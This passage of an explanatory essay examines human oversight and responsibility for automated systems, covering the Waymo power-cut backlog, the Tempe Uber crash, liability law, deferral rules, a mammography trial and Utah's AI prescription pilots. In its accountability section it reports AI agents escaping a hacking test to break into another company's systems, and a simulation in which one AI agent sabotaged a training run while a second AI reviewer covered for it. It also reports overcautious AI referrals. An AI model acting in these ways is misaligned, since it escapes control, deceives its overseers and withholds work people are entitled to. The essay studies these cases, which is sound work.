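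The researchers then gave the models ten unrelated tests. Pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers, even after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is chance, the average score for shared failure was 0.167 among pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike.

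That is a useful reduction from an inexpensive test, but the relationship is weak. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in ranks. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. A company could use the method to avoid the worst pairings but could not assume that two dissimilar models fail independently.

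Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to measure this risk when a group of reviewers votes on risky actions, such as shutting down a copy of a database. It counts the smallest number of underlying faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve a bad action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three of the reviewers read the same out-of-date monitoring data, that number is one, even if the reviewers come from different companies.

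Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the number of separate failures needed to wrongly approve the action, because the three misled reviewers can still approve it on their own. Requiring four approvals would raise that number to two. Giving the reviewers separate evidence might do the same, for example if one checks the monitoring data and another checks the record of who is using the database.

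He and Yu support this with proofs and simulations rather than records of real failures, and the count is only as reliable as the list of possible faults it is based on. The argument applies equally to people, whom they include among the possible reviewers. A manager who approves the shutdown after reading an AI summary of the same monitoring data adds a fourth approval that rests on the same evidence as the other three.

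### The San Francisco power cut

People can also fail as a backup when too many machines need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

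Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

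The overload then spread to people outside Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's account, reports that emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more calls than usual, called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. It also reports that a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that firefighters had to move another car that was in their way at the burning substation.

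The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also says it can't always separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

Fortune (2025) reported Koopman's view that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The available evidence seems to support him. It is sensible for one car to request confirmation at a dark signal, and assistants normally answer quickly. But the power cut caused hundreds of cars to send requests to the same group of assistants at once. The whole fleet shared that component, although each car had its own computers and sensors.

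Waymo's assistants work from four centres that can take over each other's work, according to its letter in the company replies published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). This redundancy protects the service if one centre loses power, but it helps much less when requests multiply, because all four centres share the same stream of requests. The connection to the cars is another shared weakness. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo's accounts blame the delays on the number of requests.

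Answering requests one by one may not clear a jam. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted in a commentary that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. If an assistant tells a car to go ahead while another Waymo is stuck in front of it, the car still can't move, so somebody has to work out which car should move first.

### How many assistants are enough

A rough calculation shows how suddenly such a queue can form. Suppose N cars each drive for D minutes between requests, and an assistant needs S minutes to answer one. If cars never had to wait, each would make a request every D + S minutes and take up S minutes of an assistant's time. The number of assistants needed is therefore

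N × S / (D + S).

If only c assistants are free and that is too few, all of them will be busy all the time, and together they will answer c/S requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer every N × S / c minutes. Subtracting the time it spends driving and being answered leaves the average wait:

N × S / c − D − S.

The next table assumes that one city has 40 available assistants, who each take one minute per answer. These figures are invented too, because Waymo has not published the real ones.

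| Situation | Assistants needed | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day: 400 cars, a request after every 60 minutes of driving | 7 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Power cut: 400 cars, a request after every 6 minutes | 58 | 3 minutes | 120 |
| Power cut with 600 cars | 86 | 8 minutes | 320 |
| Power cut: 400 cars, a request after every 12 minutes | 31 | Little | Few |

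On a normal day, the company has nearly six times as many assistants as it needs, and its average response time would show no sign of a problem. During the power cut, it has too few, and 120 cars are standing still. With 50% more cars, the wait nearly triples. A fleet can therefore outgrow its human backup without anyone noticing until the next emergency. The table is somewhat optimistic, because real requests arrive in bunches and some need an assistant with special training.

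Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings wants the federal government to make companies keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the example, staffing for the power cut all year would take about eight times as many people as the cars normally need. Training other employees to help in an emergency would be cheaper, provided they could start within minutes. Regulators would need to know how many assistants are available and how quickly more could join. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, although the company had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

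Waymo mostly chose to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask for confirmation less often, and staff get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The last row of the table suggests this can work well, since halving the requests removes most of the queue. Reducing requests also takes the assistant out of the loop at many dark intersections. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without one, but Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings involved an assistant.

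These measures are specific to power cuts, but other events can also stop many cars at once. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, the company paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither report establishes whether the assistants were overloaded again, but an alert that counts requests about dark traffic lights would not detect a flood.

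## Who answers for a failure when people and redundant machines share control

During the San Francisco power cut, a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Suppose the car had been waiting for an overworked remote assistant, and the patient had died. *Causal contribution* is how much difference the software, the assistant and the managers who set staffing levels each made to the death. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame, which usually requires that a person could have foreseen the harm and acted differently. *Legal liability* means having to pay compensation or face punishment. The *duty to explain*, often called accountability, means having to give an account of what happened.

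Different people or companies can cause a failure, deserve blame for it, pay for it and have to explain it. The assistant's late answer would have helped cause the death, but it is hard to blame somebody for being slow when a hundred cars are waiting. The managers might deserve more blame, even if they were at home that evening. An insurer might pay, and Waymo would have to explain itself to its regulator even if it had broken no law.

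### How much of the outcome the person decides

Researchers have tried to put a number on causal contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that the automation's information doesn't already settle:

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the action that the person and machine finally take, and Y is everything the machine measured, inferred and recommended. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible results, where p is the probability of each result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of zero. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once we know Y.

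Imagine software that tells a bank clerk to approve half of all loan applications and reject the other half. The clerk follows 90% of the recommendations of each kind. Half of the applications still end in approval, so H(Z) is one bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the clerk's decision with 90% confidence, which leaves

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The clerk's responsibility is therefore 0.47/1, or 47%. The next table repeats the calculation for other clerks.

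| Recommendations the clerk follows | Clerk's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% |

The score depends on how predictable the clerk is, not on whether the clerk is right. A clerk who rolled a ten-sided die to pick which recommendations to overrule would also score 47%. One who did the opposite of every recommendation would score zero, because the software would still determine every outcome. A clerk who overruled the software only once in 1,000 cases would score about 1%, even if that one decision prevented a disaster.

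Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an imaginary weapon that detects objects, classifies them as targets or not, and involves a person in the decision to fire. The person's responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from harmless objects, and close to zero when it was more than three times as good. They assumed an ideal operator, who knew how good the machine was and weighed its advice correctly. Such an operator defers to a much better machine and so hardly influences the result, even if a policy keeps them in the loop.

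Operators kept more influence when their priorities differed from the designers'. With a machine three times as good as the person, the operator's responsibility rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the operator and the machine had very different thresholds for firing. The thresholds might differ because the operator was much more worried about killing civilians. This difference in priorities is a better reason to keep a person than accuracy, though it helps only if the operator's priorities are the right ones.

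Being in the loop doesn't necessarily give a person more responsibility than being on it. An in-the-loop weapon fires only if the operator approves, while an on-the-loop weapon fires unless the operator stops it. The operator has the same information and the final say in both cases, so they make the same decisions and get the same responsibility score. Douer and Meyer claim this only for some systems, and their model ignores time. The two arrangements are equal only when the operator has time to decide. If the operator has two seconds and freezes, the first weapon doesn't fire but the second does.

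The model also assumes that the person and the machine have independent information, unlike the radiologists and the AI that read the same X-rays. Because it averages over many future cases, it is useful to a designer comparing two systems, but an investigator can't use it to determine how much one operator contributed to one crash.

### Blame for the nearest person

People often blame an operator far more than such a score would justify. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the companies that made it. The operator is the nearest and most easily identified person, even if they had little control over what happened. Air France flight 447 is one of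 her examples, because public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them unprepared.

Her argument explains well why blame can be misplaced, but it doesn't show that the nearest person is always innocent. An operator with little control might still have neglected the one thing they could do.

Other writers worry that nobody will be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers can't predict everything the machines will do, and their users can't control them, so it seems unfair to blame either. The *problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980, arises when so many people contribute to a decision that nobody can tell who is to blame for it. This problem is older than computers and can occur in any large organisation.

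A common reply is that people can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. A ship's captain answers for the ship even while asleep, and an employer pays for damage that employees do at work. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This works well for liability and the duty to explain, because a contract or a law can assign both. Moral blame is harder to assign by agreement. An officer who accepted blame for an unforeseeable accident would be honourable, but would have done nothing wrong, except perhaps by agreeing to deploy the weapon.

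Assigning responsibility in advance can also create another crumple zone. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an organisation gives someone a duty without the authority to carry it out. The remote assistants in the power cut would have been in this position if Waymo had made them personally responsible for waiting times, since they couldn't hire more assistants. Responsibility should go to the people who control the decisions that matter, which for automated systems are often about design and staffing.

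DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, applies this to a recent case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each step, which looks like a responsibility gap. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because people had made the choices that led to the break-in. OpenAI had told the agents to attempt advanced attacks, weakened their tendency to refuse such requests and relied on containment that failed.

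He also argues that liability alone isn't enough. An engineer may decide against hiding a failed safety check because it could end their career. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its owner is fined only after the damage is done. The owner therefore has to respond to the liability by setting up controls in advance, such as narrow permissions and independent approval for risky actions.

### The Tempe crash

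On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo running the company's experimental driving software, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's only occupant was a person assigned to monitor it, whom Uber called the vehicle operator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident report, reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

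| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Identified an emergency and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
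| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and expected the operator to act during it, but no alert sounded until the second was over. Even then, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not to make the impact less severe.

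The operator's phone was streaming a television show, although Uber forbade phone use, and she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react, which would probably have been enough.

Uber had removed several things that could have made up for an inattentive operator. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber switched them off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test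 with a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put a second operator in each car to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars, and added a tablet to make the recording easier. The experiment with paired monitors gives some reason to doubt that a second person would have doubled the attention on the road, but a colleague in the next seat would have noticed the operator watching a television show.

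Supervisors could have noticed it too, because every car had a camera facing the operator. They rarely watched the recordings, but those they watched between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore knew that its operators sometimes used their phones, but it still relied on a single operator's attention in each car.

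The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. But in the same report, it called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and described people as "very poor" at watching automation for failures. If the lapse was typical, the decision to depend on an attentive operator deserves at least as much attention as the operator's mistake.

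Removing the backups also increased how much the operator's inattention contributed to the death. If Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking on, her looking at her phone would probably not have killed anyone. Uber switched it off, while her duty to prevent every crash stayed the same. The company should therefore answer for making her inattention so dangerous, although she should still answer for watching television at the wheel.

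Uber laid the operator off two months later, when it closed its Tempe operation. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had two people in each car, a camera system that warned of inattention immediately, and no braking delay. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on as a backup, a fix that took at most nine months.

The NTSB explains accidents but does not assign fault for them, and federal law prevents anyone suing over an accident from using the agency's report as evidence. This probably makes companies more willing to share data with investigators, but it means a court has to establish the facts again.

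### Which machine was wrong?

Where several backups remain and all of them fail, each party can have a good excuse. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier way of scoring responsibility after an event, which gives each participant

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that participant's action made the difference. In Tempe, the operator scores 1, because her attention alone would probably have prevented the crash. Now suppose that three programs vote on whether to brake and all three are wrong. Correcting any one of them would change nothing, since the other two would still outvote it. One of the others would have to change first, so N is 1 and each program scores 1/2. If five programs vote and all five are wrong, each scores 1/3.

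Each supplier could therefore say truthfully that its own mistake made no difference. The company that built the voter could say the voter correctly passed on the majority answer, and the person watching could say every channel agreed. This is the problem of many hands, with machines as some of the contributors. The car maker that chose the programs is in the best position to answer for the combination, because only it could have checked whether they shared a weakness.

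Good records make it possible to tell which supplier was responsible. Suppose a car with three programs and a person on the loop hits a pedestrian without braking. The outcome is the same in every row of this table, but the log in each row points to a different fault.

| Program A | Program B | Program C | Voter's output | Person | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Continue | Continue | Continue | Received no alarm | Whatever B and C share, such as a camera |
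| Brake | Brake | Continue | Continue | Received no alarm | The voter |
| Brake | Brake | Continue | Brake | Cancelled the braking | What the person could see, and for how long |

A log that kept only the final command would show "continue" each time. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a log of every channel's output, the sensor data behind it, the voter's decision, any override with its exact time, and what was on the person's screen. Without the screen record, the investigator may blame someone for ignoring a warning that never appeared. DeBardeleben adds that the log should preserve who or what authorised each action, and that nobody should be able to alter it afterwards.

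Logs can provide evidence against the operator as well as for them. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it. The same records revealed the one-second braking delay, which a bystander could not have detected. However, a slight communication delay made it unclear whether the car had begun to slow down before she took the wheel.

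Someone independent also has to read the records. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. A second AI system reviewed the complete log but declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is meant to give the person some real control. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. A related article requires automatic logs, which for those systems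 must name the people who checked the match. That should help against social loafing, since the checkers know they will be named.

None of this applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 mostly does not cover cars, because the EU regulates them separately. The Act leaves compensation to other laws, such as a revised EU directive on defective products, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

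Britain's Automated Vehicles Act assigns responsibility in advance. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and answer for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the automation is on. They remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and if the car asks them to take over, they become responsible for the driving again after a set period. Under an earlier Act, the insurer pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the injured person doesn't have to find out which of three computers was wrong.

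This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the law protects the nearest person and holds the company accountable. The scheme is weakest at the handover, because a driver who has been asleep or absorbed in a film may be legally in charge before they understand the road ahead. Much therefore depends on how long the handover period is. The scheme is also untested, since the government was still consulting on its safety principles in June 2026.

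American courts usually divide responsibility after a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports.

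Tesla argued that it shouldn't have to pay for what a distracted driver did. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla also claims that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek (2026). That would reduce the total to about $170 million.

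The company's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when four business groups filed a brief supporting the company. The plaintiffs had said the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. According to the brief, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), these features were not standard in 2019, and no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. The groups warn that punishing a company for leaving out further safeguards will discourage it from offering any. They also point out that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for things that aren't there.

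The argument about braking is reasonable. It also helps Tesla that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's own speed control. The argument about attention is weaker. About two years before McGee dropped his phone, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to get better at detecting when drivers stop paying attention, following a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, that also involved a Tesla on Autopilot. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a "reasonably foreseeable manner". By 2019, it was easy to foresee that some drivers would look away.

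The jury's 33% is a judgment about fault, and Douer and Meyer's formula could not have produced it. It is still a more careful answer than blaming only the driver or only the company, but it came more than six years after the crash and could change on appeal. Under the British approach, everyone would know beforehand who has to answer for a failure, but it covers only cars that the government has approved to drive themselves. Autopilot requires constant supervision, so McGee would still have been the driver under the British scheme.

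### A person in name only

Laws that depend on whether a person is involved give companies a reason to say that one is. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name this practice after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. A company can describe a system as having a human in the loop without saying what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether they ever do.

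Wilson and colleagues give two examples from European law. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation may escape the restriction by having an employee approve each decision. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU withdrew in 2025, would have given companies the same incentive by excluding systems in which a person played a role. The EU's Court of Justice limited the loophole in data protection law in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final choice.

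They also object to the image of the loop. It came from robotics, where signals travel from sensors to a controller and back to the machine, and a person could be part of that circuit. A system that recommends whether to grant a loan has no such circuit, so calling the loan officer "in the loop" may suggest more control than anyone has demonstrated. The term is still useful if it is strictly defined, but even then it describes a procedure that a clerk could follow while approving everything.

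Nobody knows how common empty oversight is. Wilson and colleagues argue about it without measuring it, and they propose surveys of how often people overrule AI systems in their daily work. The results would be hard to interpret, because a clerk who never overrules a machine might be careless or might be using a very good machine. An employer could tell the difference by planting mistakes, as airport security does. If the clerk catches almost none of them, the employer can't fairly blame the clerk for missing a real one, and shouldn't tell customers that a person checks every decision.

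## How to withdraw people from the loop and bring them back

A clerk who misses nearly every planted mistake isn't protecting anyone, so the employer may decide to let the software work alone. An organisation can withdraw people gradually, either *by case*, letting the machine handle some cases and pass the rest to people, or *by stage*, having people check less of the work as evidence builds that the machine does it well. Many organisations do both, and a careful one also decides beforehand what would make it bring people back.

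### Which cases to pass on

To withdraw people by case, an organisation needs a *deferral rule*, which determines which cases the machine passes to a person. A sensible rule is to pass on a case when

person's expected loss + cost of the person's time < machine's expected loss.

The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose an insurer's software sorts claims into four groups by how likely it is to be wrong about them. A mistake costs $500, and a clerk's time costs $8 per claim (all figures are invented).

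| Share of claims | Software wrong | Clerk wrong | Software's expected loss | Clerk's expected loss plus time | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5% | 1% | $2.50 | $13 | Software |
| 20% | 3% | 2% | $15 | $18 | Software |
| 8% | 8% | 4% | $40 | $28 | Clerk |
| 2% | 30% | 30% | $150 | $158 | Software, unless someone can get more information |

Under this rule, the clerk reads 8% of the claims. The average cost per claim is about $10, compared with $11 if the software decided everything and $18 if the clerk did.

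In the second row, the clerk is more accurate than the software, but the extra accuracy saves $5 and costs $8 of the clerk's time. The claims in the last row are the hardest for the software and just as hard for the clerk, so passing them on adds cost without preventing any mistakes. The insurer would do better to ask the customer for another document. This row is easier to get wrong because it seems natural to give people the cases that are hardest for the machine.

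To apply the rule, an organisation must know how often its staff are wrong on each kind of case, and few organisations measure this. The rule also fails if the machine's estimate of its own accuracy is wrong. If the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence, it keeps the case and nobody sees the mistake. To find such mistakes, people have to check a random sample of the cases the machine kept.

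Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy for chest X-rays would assign most patients to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. No hospital followed that policy in their experiment, but Swedish researchers have tried a more cautious form of deferral on real patients.

### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). Double reading finds more cancers than a single reading but takes a lot of time. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that most need a second reader.

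In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in which a computer randomly assigned each woman to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the images unaided, then again with the software's marks on suspicious areas.

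Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,033 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, from 105,934 women. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women it clears.

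| | With AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (first 80,033 women) | 244 | 203 |
| Readings by radiologists (first 80,033 women) | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (final) | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (final) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (final) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers. The difference in detection shown in the table could still be chance (p = 0.052), but the evidence for the later difference in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives a later detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

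The trial supports the claim that AI-assisted reading doesn't lead to many more interval cancers, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted reading prevents them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less reading. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI group narrowly met that limit.

It is also unclear why radiologists in the AI group found more cancers. They had fewer second readers, but they also had the risk scores and the marks on the images, and the trial didn't test these changes separately. My best guess is that the scores and marks helped, since removing a reader can't by itself reveal a tumour.

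The trial kept radiologists on every examination. In earlier studies, the same software gave its highest score, 10, to 87–90% of the cancers that screening detected. If this also held in the trial, about 24 to 32 of the 244 cancers were among the 36,000 examinations with lower scores, or roughly one cancer per 1,100 to 1,500 examinations. The tenth of examinations that scored 10 would have had about one per 18 or 19. It makes sense to concentrate second readers on that tenth, but a programme that let the software clear the rest alone would have missed those 24 to 32 cancers.

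The study covered a single round of screening in one region of Sweden, and results could differ with less experienced radiologists (AJMC, 2026).

### From a silent trial to exceptions

An organisation that withdraws people by stage usually has four arrangements to choose from.

| Stage | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Makes decisions that nobody acts on | The whole job, as before |
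| Full review | Recommends a decision | Approve or reject every recommendation |
| Sampled review | Acts by itself | Check a share of its work afterwards |
| Exception handling | Acts, except on the cases it passes on | Decide those cases |

A silent trial gives the fairest comparison, because the person decides without seeing the machine's answer. In full review the person sees it, so automation bias can make the machine look more accurate than it is. Silent trials suit paperwork and X-rays better than driving, where the car's actions change what happens next.

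Sampled review takes people out of the loop because the machine's decision takes effect before anyone checks it. It is safest where a mistake does little harm before someone can correct it. Exception handling takes people out of routine cases and leaves them the unusual ones, so a company can combine it with any of the later stages. The robotaxi companies' remote assistants handle such exceptions, and the San Francisco power cut showed the risk of many arriving at once.

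### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying this kind of staged withdrawal in medicine. In October 2025, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew doctors' prescriptions. The software verifies the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other drugs, and either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

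In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, doctors were originally going to review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office still has to approve the move.

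Checking 250 renewals in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, gives better evidence of safety. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups and doctors had found no mistakes, the method behind the 3/n rule would only show that the error rate in each group was below about 11%. With 250 clean renewals in a group, the limit falls to about 1.2%. A long run of correct renewals for blood pressure tablets is also weak evidence that the software can renew antidepressants safely.

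In a similar pilot, Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires it to pass two stages before doctors review only monthly random samples. Doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and their agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. The AI could pass the first stage with four disagreements, and the true rate of disagreement could still be about 3.6%. The second stage is therefore useful, although any mistakes it finds will already have reached patients.

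Doctronic's first results would not have passed either gate. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

A second doctor then reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors supported renewal in 97% of cases. Because of how the cases were chosen, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. It is reasonable to check whether the first doctor was too cautious, since doctors also disagree with each other, but a fairer check would also send the second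 doctor a sample of the cases that the first had approved. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the software to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but it would change the deferral rule, so the earlier agreement rate would no longer describe the cases the software keeps. Mello warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval without the same scrutiny.

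Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026, arguing that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones, when the software will send refills straight to pharmacists.

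Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. In the second phase, according to Fierce Healthcare, the company will check 10% of cases, much less than the full review of 1,000 that Mello described. If the software made ten mistakes in 1,000 renewals, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state would have to decide again for it to continue.

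By the spring, there was also little evidence that patients benefited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but said that most measures of benefit would come in later phases. This is a drawback of starting cautiously, because the software can't save much of a doctor's time while the doctor reviews every renewal.

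### Empty driver's seats

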